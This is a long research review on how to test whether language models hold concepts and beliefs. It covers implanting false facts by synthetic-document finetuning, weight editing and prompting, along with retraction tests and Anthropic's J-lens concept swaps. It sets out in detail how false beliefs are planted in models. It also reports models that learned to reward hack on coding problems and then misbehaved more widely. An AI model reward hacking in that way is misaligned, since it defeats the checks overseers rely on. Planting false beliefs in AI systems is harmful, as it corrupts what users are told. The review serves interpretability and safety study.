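Suppose a tester convinces a model that Adams won a majority in Fenwick. The model should conclude that there will be no runoff and that the staff will cost $10,000. It still uses MAJORITY as before, but reasons from a different fact about Adams. Now suppose the tester convinces the model that "majority" means the largest share of the votes. This changes which inferences the model draws, so its answers should change for every election, shareholder meeting and jury in which the largest share is less than half.

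On an inferential account, this difference is one of degree, because nobody has found a sharp line between the inferences that determine a concept and those that don't. A model that gives a higher oven temperature for cakes still has the concept CAKE, since nearly everything else it infers about cakes is unchanged. But if a model accepts that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, it is hard to say whether it has a strange belief about addition or has replaced ADDITION with another concept.

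Changing a belief can still be a good test of concepts. The reasoning from 450°F to a maintenance budget depends on concepts that the researchers did not change, such as OVEN and WEAR. If the estimate rises for the right reason, the model has used some of the inferences that belong to those concepts.

### Twenty-four implanted facts

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind. It tests whether edited models really believe implanted facts by measuring "belief depth", the extent to which a model uses an implanted fact in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally as it represents true facts.

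The researchers implanted 24 facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The facts fall into four classes based on how hard they should be to implant.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
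| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The cake fact is one of the egregious ones. It also includes frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, where a normal recipe needs a teaspoon or two. The class of later events is the least informative, because the researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events hadn't happened. Even the unmodified model often rated the false version as more plausible. The published list also includes an attack on two Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really took place, so either the list gives the true version of that event or the researchers implanted a true statement.

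Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For the prompting method, they had Anthropic's language model, Claude, write 20 system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one.

The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, as a table that turns a vector $k$ for a subject, such as the temperature for baking cakes, into a vector $v$ for what the model associates with it. It then looks for a change $\Delta$ that approximately satisfies

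$$(W + \Delta)k = v_{\text{new}} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta K_0 = 0,$$

where the columns of $K_0$ come from a large sample of Wikipedia text. The first condition installs the new association, and the second leaves the model's treatment of other subjects alone.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on documents that another model wrote as if the false fact were true. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the fact is true. A model used this description to generate 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Including the web pages made Llama less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

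### From cakes to maintenance budgets

Three tests measured how far each fact spread. In the first, the model did a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a cake recipe. In the second, it answered a question about a direct consequence, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. In the third, it made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few assumed quantities. The researchers use the maintenance budget as the example in their summary.

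Some invented figures show how such an estimate should change. Suppose a bakery chain has 40 ovens and pays $600 to replace an oven's heating element. If each element lasts three years at 350°F, the chain spends $8,000 a year on replacements. If each lasts only two years at 450°F, it spends $12,000 a year. The model has to infer the oven temperature from the cakes, the wear on the elements from the temperature, and the replacement cost from the wear.

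Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used the implanted facts in all three tests, but they did so less often in practical tasks when the fact was blatantly false. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

AlphaEdit mostly failed. Its format requires short pairs of subject and object, but a fact like the one about Kansas needs more context. Without that context, the model couldn't connect the edited statements to each other, but when the researchers included it, the vector for the subject also carried information about the surrounding words. The condition that protects other knowledge may have contributed, since it could also protect facts about ovens that should have changed.

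### Acting as if a fact were true

The success of prompting makes it harder to use distant consequences as evidence of belief. People can work out what follows from a supposition they know to be false, and a language model may do the same with a statement in its prompt. A belief and a supposition can have the same consequences, but asking what is really true should distinguish them.

Slocum and colleagues therefore challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment in 2022. The prompted model, which had been answering that the amendment passed, now answered that it failed. The model trained on documents still answered that it passed, by 52% to 48%.

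They also showed each model an answer containing the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model corrected the result and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, so it had kept the true fact. The trained model made a confused objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Across the 24 facts, prompted models often gave up the implanted fact when challenged. Trained models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious facts.

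In a third test, Claude argued against the implanted fact over four turns. Trained models mostly held their position here too, but some of Claude's arguments were poor. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude repeatedly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. A measure that needs a majority passes with either 52% or 70%, so someone who correctly remembered a narrow result would also have held their position.

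Trained models gave up the false fact much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth than when the evidence was weaker. But a search result that supported the falsehood misled the unmodified model about as easily. A model that changes its answer after reading a web page may therefore be relying on the page rather than revealing a belief it held all along.

To check more directly whether a trained model might only be pretending, the researchers also told the unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned the subtle falsehoods and the false earlier events much more often than the trained models.

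In another experiment, every training document began with a warning that its contents were false. This made little difference, except for egregious facts. But when the training conversations included an instruction to pretend that the fact was true, the model didn't believe the fact after training. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this kind of training changes how the model plays a role without changing what it normally treats as true. This is plausible, but they did not look inside the model to check it.

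The researchers implanted six of the false facts into Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and encouraged it in four ways to think longer and more critically. None of the four consistently reduced its belief in the falsehoods, and it changed its position while reasoning at most about 10% of the time. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F is commonly recommended for cakes but still chose 450°F. The researchers tried no more than about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Developers may also never have trained the model to question its own beliefs.

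One of the trained models used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to critique a text that stated it. It is especially hard to say whether this model believed the law, because its solutions and its critique support opposite answers. Queloz and Beckmann's idea that a model contains several competing mechanisms fits this behaviour, but so does the simpler explanation that a request to find errors makes the model look for conflicts with what it learned earlier.

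*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this sort of problem is unavoidable. Checking whether training has implanted a belief requires the same methods as finding out what any model believes, and role-play and sensitivity to context complicate both. The paper adds that whether a belief varies with context probably depends more on its subject than on how the model acquired it. The gravity example seems to support this, since the model must have read many correct statements of the law.

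### Probes for truth

Linear probes offer some evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant, then applied it to the implanted facts and the truths they had replaced. For most facts outside the egregious class, both prompting and training on documents made the probe classify the falsehood as true and the truth as false.

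This result is less impressive than it sounds because the probe's output was much the same for prompted models, which often stopped asserting the fact as soon as someone questioned it. The probe may therefore detect what the model is currently treating as true, even if only as a supposition.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 facts they had not implanted, trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested it on the one left out. The probe recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. But among the facts implanted by training on documents, it missed all the later events and three of the five earlier ones, which suggests that the model represented these much like real knowledge.

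The model may not have disbelieved all the falsehoods that the probe did recognise. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a statement was associated with normal or unusual things.

### Consequences learned from the documents

A larger weakness in the design concerns what the training documents contained. A false fact rarely determines all its own consequences. Under the real law of gravity, a planet four times as far from its star takes 8 times as long to complete an orbit. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a circular orbit at that distance would take

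$$4^2 = 16$$

times as long. Should the model conclude that the lengths of the planets' years are different, or that something else keeps them as they are? The researchers dealt with such questions by including background, supporting reasoning and possible implications in the description of each false world. As a result, some documents may have stated the very consequences that the tests asked about, and the model could have learned these without inferring them.

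In one published example of the problem, the implanted fact was that human traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The question asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance.

| Model | Programmes | Students in each | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents | 14 | 68 | $66 million |
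| Prompted | 23 | 20 | $23 million |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 17 | 25 | $23.4 million |

The trained model cited an invented neuroscientist and an invented hedge fund from the description of the false world. Its estimate was much higher than the others, mainly because it assumed larger classes and added $12.7 million from research partnerships. It didn't derive the class sizes or the $12.7 million from the Fibonacci effect. The prompted model also mentioned the effect, but its estimate was almost the same as that of the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the implanted fact. On this one question, mentioning the fact clearly didn't mean that a model had reasoned from it.

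Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description. It did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about distant consequences. They conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge. But varied documents are also likely to mention more of the consequences, which could also explain the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model without any document that mentions maintenance, then ask it about the maintenance budget.

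*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* studies how an implanted fact affects neighbouring beliefs, and one of its pairs of statements would suit this approach. A model trained on the discovery of a new planet in 2025 might also predict new astronomy textbooks in 2026. The tester would have to keep any mention of textbooks out of the training documents. It would also help to report results separately for near and distant consequences, because in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, the effects of training models on political opinions weakened as questions moved further from the training topics.

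### How the answers were judged

Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, following different instructions for different tests. For Fermi estimates, an answer counted as evidence of belief in the false fact only if it included specific false details, such as a baking temperature of 450°F. Claude marked answers without details specific to either world as ambiguous, and the researchers excluded them. This prevents a high estimate from counting as belief when the model had another reason for it. But it also excludes an answer if the model silently reasoned from hotter ovens to a cost of $12,000, even though multi-step probes are meant to detect such reasoning.

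For questions about direct consequences, Claude was to count an answer that mentioned no false details as belief in the truth. Suppose that 30 answers out of 100 mention details of the false world, 10 mention details of the real one and 60 mention neither. The belief rate would be 30% by the rule for direct consequences, but by the rule for Fermi estimates it would be

$$\frac{30}{30+10} = 75\%.$$

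A higher rate on Fermi estimates would therefore not show that the fact had spread further than its direct consequences.

Comparing the estimates would avoid some of these problems. A tester could implant 450°F in one copy of a model and 250°F in another, then ask each for the budget many times. If the first copy consistently gave higher figures than the original model and the second gave lower ones, the temperature would be affecting the calculation, whether or not the answers mentioned it.

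### Believing whatever is in a tag

Another experiment partly addresses the worry that models learn the consequences from documents. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model, a version of Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about roughly 10,000 false facts and put the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

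The belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. The unmodified model's answers usually relied on the fact but cited its source, so the belief rate on simple questions was 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

For most kinds of fact, the new model reasoned from a fact in the tag nearly as often as a model trained on thousands of documents about that fact. This held for direct consequences and Fermi estimates. No training document discussed the new facts, so the model must have worked out their consequences or invented them. It invented some things, including authorities who supported the false claim. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so they may have been easier for the model than a typical false claim.

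A model can also raise its belief rate by learning not to mention the prompt, which makes the rate a weaker measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for leaving the source out, and warn that this makes a high score harder to trust. When a user questioned its answers or said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave up the fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact.

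They therefore examined the model's middle layers with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity there into the words that it makes more likely. When the unmodified model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent. In the trained model, these words were no more prominent for the false fact than for true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model was not internally rejecting the false fact, although it could have done so in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

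The study also found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Implanting a fact may therefore change an answer because the model has become more credulous in general, not because the answer follows from the new fact. Questions about unrelated subjects can reveal this.

### A belief that did not guide learning

A belief affects how someone interprets new experience as well as the answers they give now. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a belief about reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the hacking was acceptable largely prevented this.

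Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same result with an implanted belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including hostile prompts and debate. They then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had never seen the documents. The model seemed to hold the belief, but the belief did not prevent the misbehaviour and may have made it worse.

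Documents that created a new association worked as intended. When they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding an association is easier than overriding one, which fits the earlier finding that implausible facts are the hardest to implant. But whether cheating is acceptable is a question of values, so the result may not apply to factual beliefs, such as those about cakes or Kansas.

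### Withdrawing the reason for a conclusion

A tester can also retract a statement without denying it, which leaves open whether it was true. Suppose Fenwick holds no runoff if one candidate has a majority or if the other candidates withdraw, and the tester tells the model that both happened. If the tester then retracts the statement about the majority, the model should still answer that there will be no runoff, because the other candidates withdrew.

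Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. After the model chooses B, the tester withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. In other cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

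The models answered every initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. If the test had included only cases where the answer should change, the models would have appeared to handle withdrawals very well. A model could get all of those cases right by always dropping its first answer and picking the best of the other candidates.

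The models may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, as people sometimes do. But some of the written reasoning contained a more specific mistake about what priority implies. After the tester withdrew a candidate's priority, the model treated that candidate as disqualified and compared only the others.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to consider the remaining evidence helped much less, by 8.6 points on this task and 3.2 points on average over four tasks. In two tasks based on formal logic, models also did worse when the answer should stay the same, but in one about tracking events they did slightly worse when it should change. Further training on such cases improved accuracy considerably within each task, but gains on the other tasks were smaller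 and less consistent. The models apparently learned to handle withdrawn evidence mainly in the kind of problem they had practised.

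## Swapping a concept inside the model

A tester can also change a concept while a model is answering, without retraining the model or changing its prompt. If one vector in the activations stands for France and another for China, and the model uses the France vector to work out the country's capital, language and continent, replacing it with the China vector should change all three answers, from Paris, French and Europe to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made swaps like this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One swap can test several consequences of a concept, so it gives more direct evidence of the concept's inferential role than a linear probe does.

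### What a linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can detect FRANCE in activations that the model never uses to answer, as with MAMMAL in the question about the vixen. Anthropic's short research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares such information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it named soccer. When they replaced its internal representation of soccer with one of rugby, it named rugby, so the model was using that representation to answer.

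A probe may also detect a different concept from the one its builders intended, because several concepts can fit the same labelled examples. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe for true statements might instead detect statements that experts widely believe. They mention a truth probe that was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. In studies of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, the results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour (black or white) or by player (mine or yours).

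The same could happen with MAJORITY. In a two-candidate election without a tie, whoever has the largest share of the votes also has more than half. If a tester trained a probe only on such elections, the labels would fit PLURALITY as well as MAJORITY, and the probe's accuracy wouldn't show which one the model represents.

### The Jacobian lens

To swap two concepts, researchers need a vector for each. Gurnee and colleagues find these vectors with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

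Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and let $z_s$ be the final-layer vector at position $s$. A small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ will change the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a final-layer vector changes when each number in $h_{\ell,t}$ changes slightly. In a single prompt, these effects depend partly on what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

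$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{s \ge t},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all the prompts and over all pairs of positions in which $s$ is the same as $t$ or later.

To read an activation, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vectors into a score for every token, norm rescales a vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token.

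The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so almost any activation could be written as a mixture of J-lens vectors. In practice, only about 25 are strongly active at once. The J-space is therefore defined as the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance. The J-lens word lists start to make sense about a third of the way through the model, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token.

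An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. It often works in later layers but fails in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, which makes it poor at finding intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output. On a question whose intermediate was Mars and whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from early on, because it had learned to predict the answer.

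### From eight legs to six

Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The intermediate concept, spider, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers.

To replace it with ANT, the researchers put the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side as the two columns of a matrix $V$. They then compute

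$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors that together come closest to reproducing $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Suppose, for example, that $c = (5, 1)$. Then $\sigma(c) = (1, 5)$, so the swap subtracts 4 times the "spider" vector and adds 4 times the "ant" vector. Everything in the activation that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

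When the researchers make this change at every token position, the model's top answer becomes 6. The later layers apparently work out the number of legs from whichever animal the earlier layers supply.

In another example, the model answers a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small". The J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, and swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model therefore seems to use a representation of BIG that doesn't depend on the language it is writing in.

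A third prompt lists past choices between A and B, ending in A, and includes a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one letter. In the happy version, the J-lens shows "repeat" and the model answers A; in the sad version, it shows "switch" and the model answers B. When the researchers swapped "repeat" and "switch" inside the model, both answers reversed. "Switch" is connected with the letter B only in this prompt, so the model can't have taken the letter from a stored association.

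### Checking that the model uses the intermediate

Gurnee and colleagues tried the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% each for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (All three models are from 2025.)

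Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the two answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation, in which the swap could succeed without the model inferring anything. The vectors for "spider" and "8" might overlap, because spiders and eight legs so often go together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then directly replace some of the 8 with some of the 6, and should start to work at the same depth as swapping the answers.

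The researchers also tested whether the J-space plays a special role in this reasoning. For each of 90 two-step prompts, they built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging the activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate and subtracting the average for all intermediates. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder.

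| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to fit the replacement |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the intermediate's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row matters because later layers can use the remainder to work out the concept again and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder had almost no effect. A classifier trained on these activations could therefore succeed using information that has little effect on the answer.

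For one problem with two intermediate steps, $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The calculation requires this order, whereas Liu and colleagues found an inverted order in Llama 3 8B with four-hop questions.

### One swap and several answers

The France test is closer to the idea of an inferential role, because the researchers made the same swap for every question. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

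The word "France" appears in these prompts, so swapping the concept for China has much the same effect as changing the word to "China". Claude can already name the capital of China when asked. The swap adds evidence that the model forms a representation of the word in its middle layers, and that several different computations then use this representation.

The larger test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four functions, such as a country's capital, and 12 swaps for each function, which made 192 trials. The target answer ranked first in 76 of them, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded and none of the 48 number swaps did, so the other 34 successes must have come from the 96 month and animal swaps.

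These totals count each answer separately, but the argument for a shared representation depends on answers changing together. Each of the 12 country swaps applied to four functions. The six failures must have involved at least two swaps and at most six, so between 6 and 10 of the 12 swaps changed all four answers. This is good evidence for a shared representation of countries, but the overall rate of 76 out of 192 doesn't support the same conclusion about concepts in general.

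Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space. They also suggest that it may represent these numbers in the J-space's counterpart inside the model, but in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept or doesn't use it.

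### A Spanish passage that stays Spanish

In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers then gave it several tasks and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question's words.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
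| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Writes in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the passage. Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed to match the swap almost every time, while answers in the last two tasks were largely unaffected. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. So even a lens built from average causal effects can show a concept that the model isn't using for the current task.

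*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, takes the result to mean that Claude has at least two routes for using the same fact. One supports automatic language processing, and the other makes the concept SPANISH available for reports and flexible reasoning.

Claude could use two routes without having two concepts of Spanish. A child can speak Spanish at home for years before learning that the language is called Spanish, and adults can often hear that a speaker has changed language without recognising either one. Continuing the passage and noticing the inserted sentence may therefore require skill with the language but not the concept SPANISH. The swap changed answers only on the tasks that depend on inferences from SPANISH, such as identifying an author who wrote in the language. On a strictly inferential account of concepts, Claude could have one concept of Spanish and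 a separate ability to write it. If a concept also includes its direct effects on action, the swap changed only part of the concept.

The researchers swapped the vectors only at the words of the question, so the passage still carried all its information about Spanish. This may help explain why the continuation stayed in Spanish, but it can't explain the whole result, because the model had access to the same passage when it answered "French".

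A similar experiment used line lengths. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters are in a line. During this task, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They also used a multi-step probe, asking for the first letter of the number, and the same swap changed the answer from F for "forty" to S for "sixty".

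The J-space can also contain suppositions. The researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the output of a linear probe for the code's language, with the probe's J-space part removed, barely changed, whereas real Python code changed it strongly. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" may likewise make the model answer as if the passage were French while other parts of its processing still represent it as Spanish. If so, the swap shows what the model infers from the concept, but not what it takes to be true of the passage.

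Another test checked whether Claude could use a concept to rule out an answer. The researchers gave it a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. After they removed the "France" vector from the earlier part of the layers where the J-space is active, Claude could still name France. But when asked for a different country, it wrongly gave the implied answer about five times as often as before. Asking only for the country described would not have revealed this effect.

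### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's most active contents without replacing them, taking out the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position in a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would measure effects on reasoning and not just on the ability to say a word. They varied the treatment's strength by widening the band.

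At the highest strength, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and answering questions whose answers it could copy from a passage.

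A model can lose nearly all of its ability to combine two facts and still get almost the same score on a multiple-choice exam, which is strong evidence against relying on single-question evaluation.

Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise carry. A tester who wants to use the J-lens to find an unspoken concept should therefore ask for an immediate answer.

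The boundary between the two groups of tasks isn't entirely clear. Anthropic includes recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell below Haiku's. Unlike multiple-choice tests, TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer instead of choosing one. The J-space may therefore matter for producing an answer from memory as well as for combining facts.

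Removing ten directions at every position could also damage a model in ways unrelated to concepts. The researchers compared this with removing random directions, and found that most predictions of ordinary text changed much less than answers to two-step questions. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it may have contributed to particular scores.

### Other explanations for a successful swap

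Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He finds the evidence for a shared space of intermediate results compelling but considers another explanation for some of the swaps.

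The model might have a general "Frenchness" direction that gives Paris when added to a direction for capital cities, and France when added to a direction for countries. It could then name the capital of the country that makes champagne without identifying France and inferring its capital. It would associate champagne with Frenchness, recognise separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two directions.

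Nanda doubts this explanation for Claude because swapping the intermediate worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between them. If France and Paris both depended on Frenchness, the two swaps should work about equally well. But this comparison comes from the two-step prompts, not the test in which one swap changed several facts about a country. Swaps also worked best for countries, whose capitals, languages and currencies are strongly associated with them. The case of A and B is better evidence of reasoning, since no general "B-ness" could connect that letter with switching.

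A swap can also put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. In the example with $c = (5, 1)$, a double-strength swap subtracts 8 from the amount of "spider" and adds 8 to the amount of "ant", which leaves −3 and 9. Nanda adds that J-lens vectors are noisy estimates, and that the noise probably matters more when researchers change an activation than when they only read it. These problems could easily explain why some swaps fail. They explain the successes less convincingly, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to keep giving the correct answer for the replacement concept.

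Each J-lens vector also stands for a single token, but many words consist of several, so BLACKMAIL shows up only as "black". The researchers therefore developed a "template lens" for longer words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a word without including it, then compared the activations at the end of those passages with those for other words. They used the resulting vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model as it answered a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens was much less successful on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well on short and long ones. However, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

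A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Adams", "majority" and "runoff" might all appear in the J-lens whether the model judged that Adams had a majority or that he didn't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that models may organise concepts into relations that the J-lens can't detect.

In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are available for many uses, but they aren't convinced that these form a single connected system. The J-lens selects vectors for their influence on what the model writes, so the vectors might have little else in common. The underlying system, if there is one, may also contain concepts that no token matches, such as a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on. Whether the system is connected matters for Anthropic's comparison with the global workspace, a theory of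 how information becomes conscious in the brain. It matters less for testing a particular concept, because FRANCE can support inferences about capitals and currencies whether or not it shares a workspace with every other concept.

### Results on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. But Anthropic has published the code, and ready-made lenses exist for dozens of open models. *J-Space* used one to reproduce the reading of a concept, but not the swap, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the model processed a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the lens's top word was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens found "spider" only after layer 26.

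Nanda and two junior researchers attempted a fuller replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Experiments with several languages and with misspelled words gave results similar to Anthropic's, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. A model that uses the intermediate before computing the answer should show the opposite. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

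Nanda suspects that the factual questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, for which the Frenchness explanation may be true. The other failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. Nanda still considers the paper's central claim replicated, which is reasonable if that claim is that the J-lens finds meaningful intermediate concepts. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a model reasons from one fact to another through such a concept, is so far much better for Claude than for any open model.

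### Combining swaps with inferential probes

A J-lens vector is labelled with a word that may not match the concept the vector represents. Suppose a model has learned to use "majority" for the largest share of the votes. The J-lens would still label the relevant direction "majority", because that direction makes the model more likely to write that word. Only the model's inferences could show that the concept is PLURALITY.

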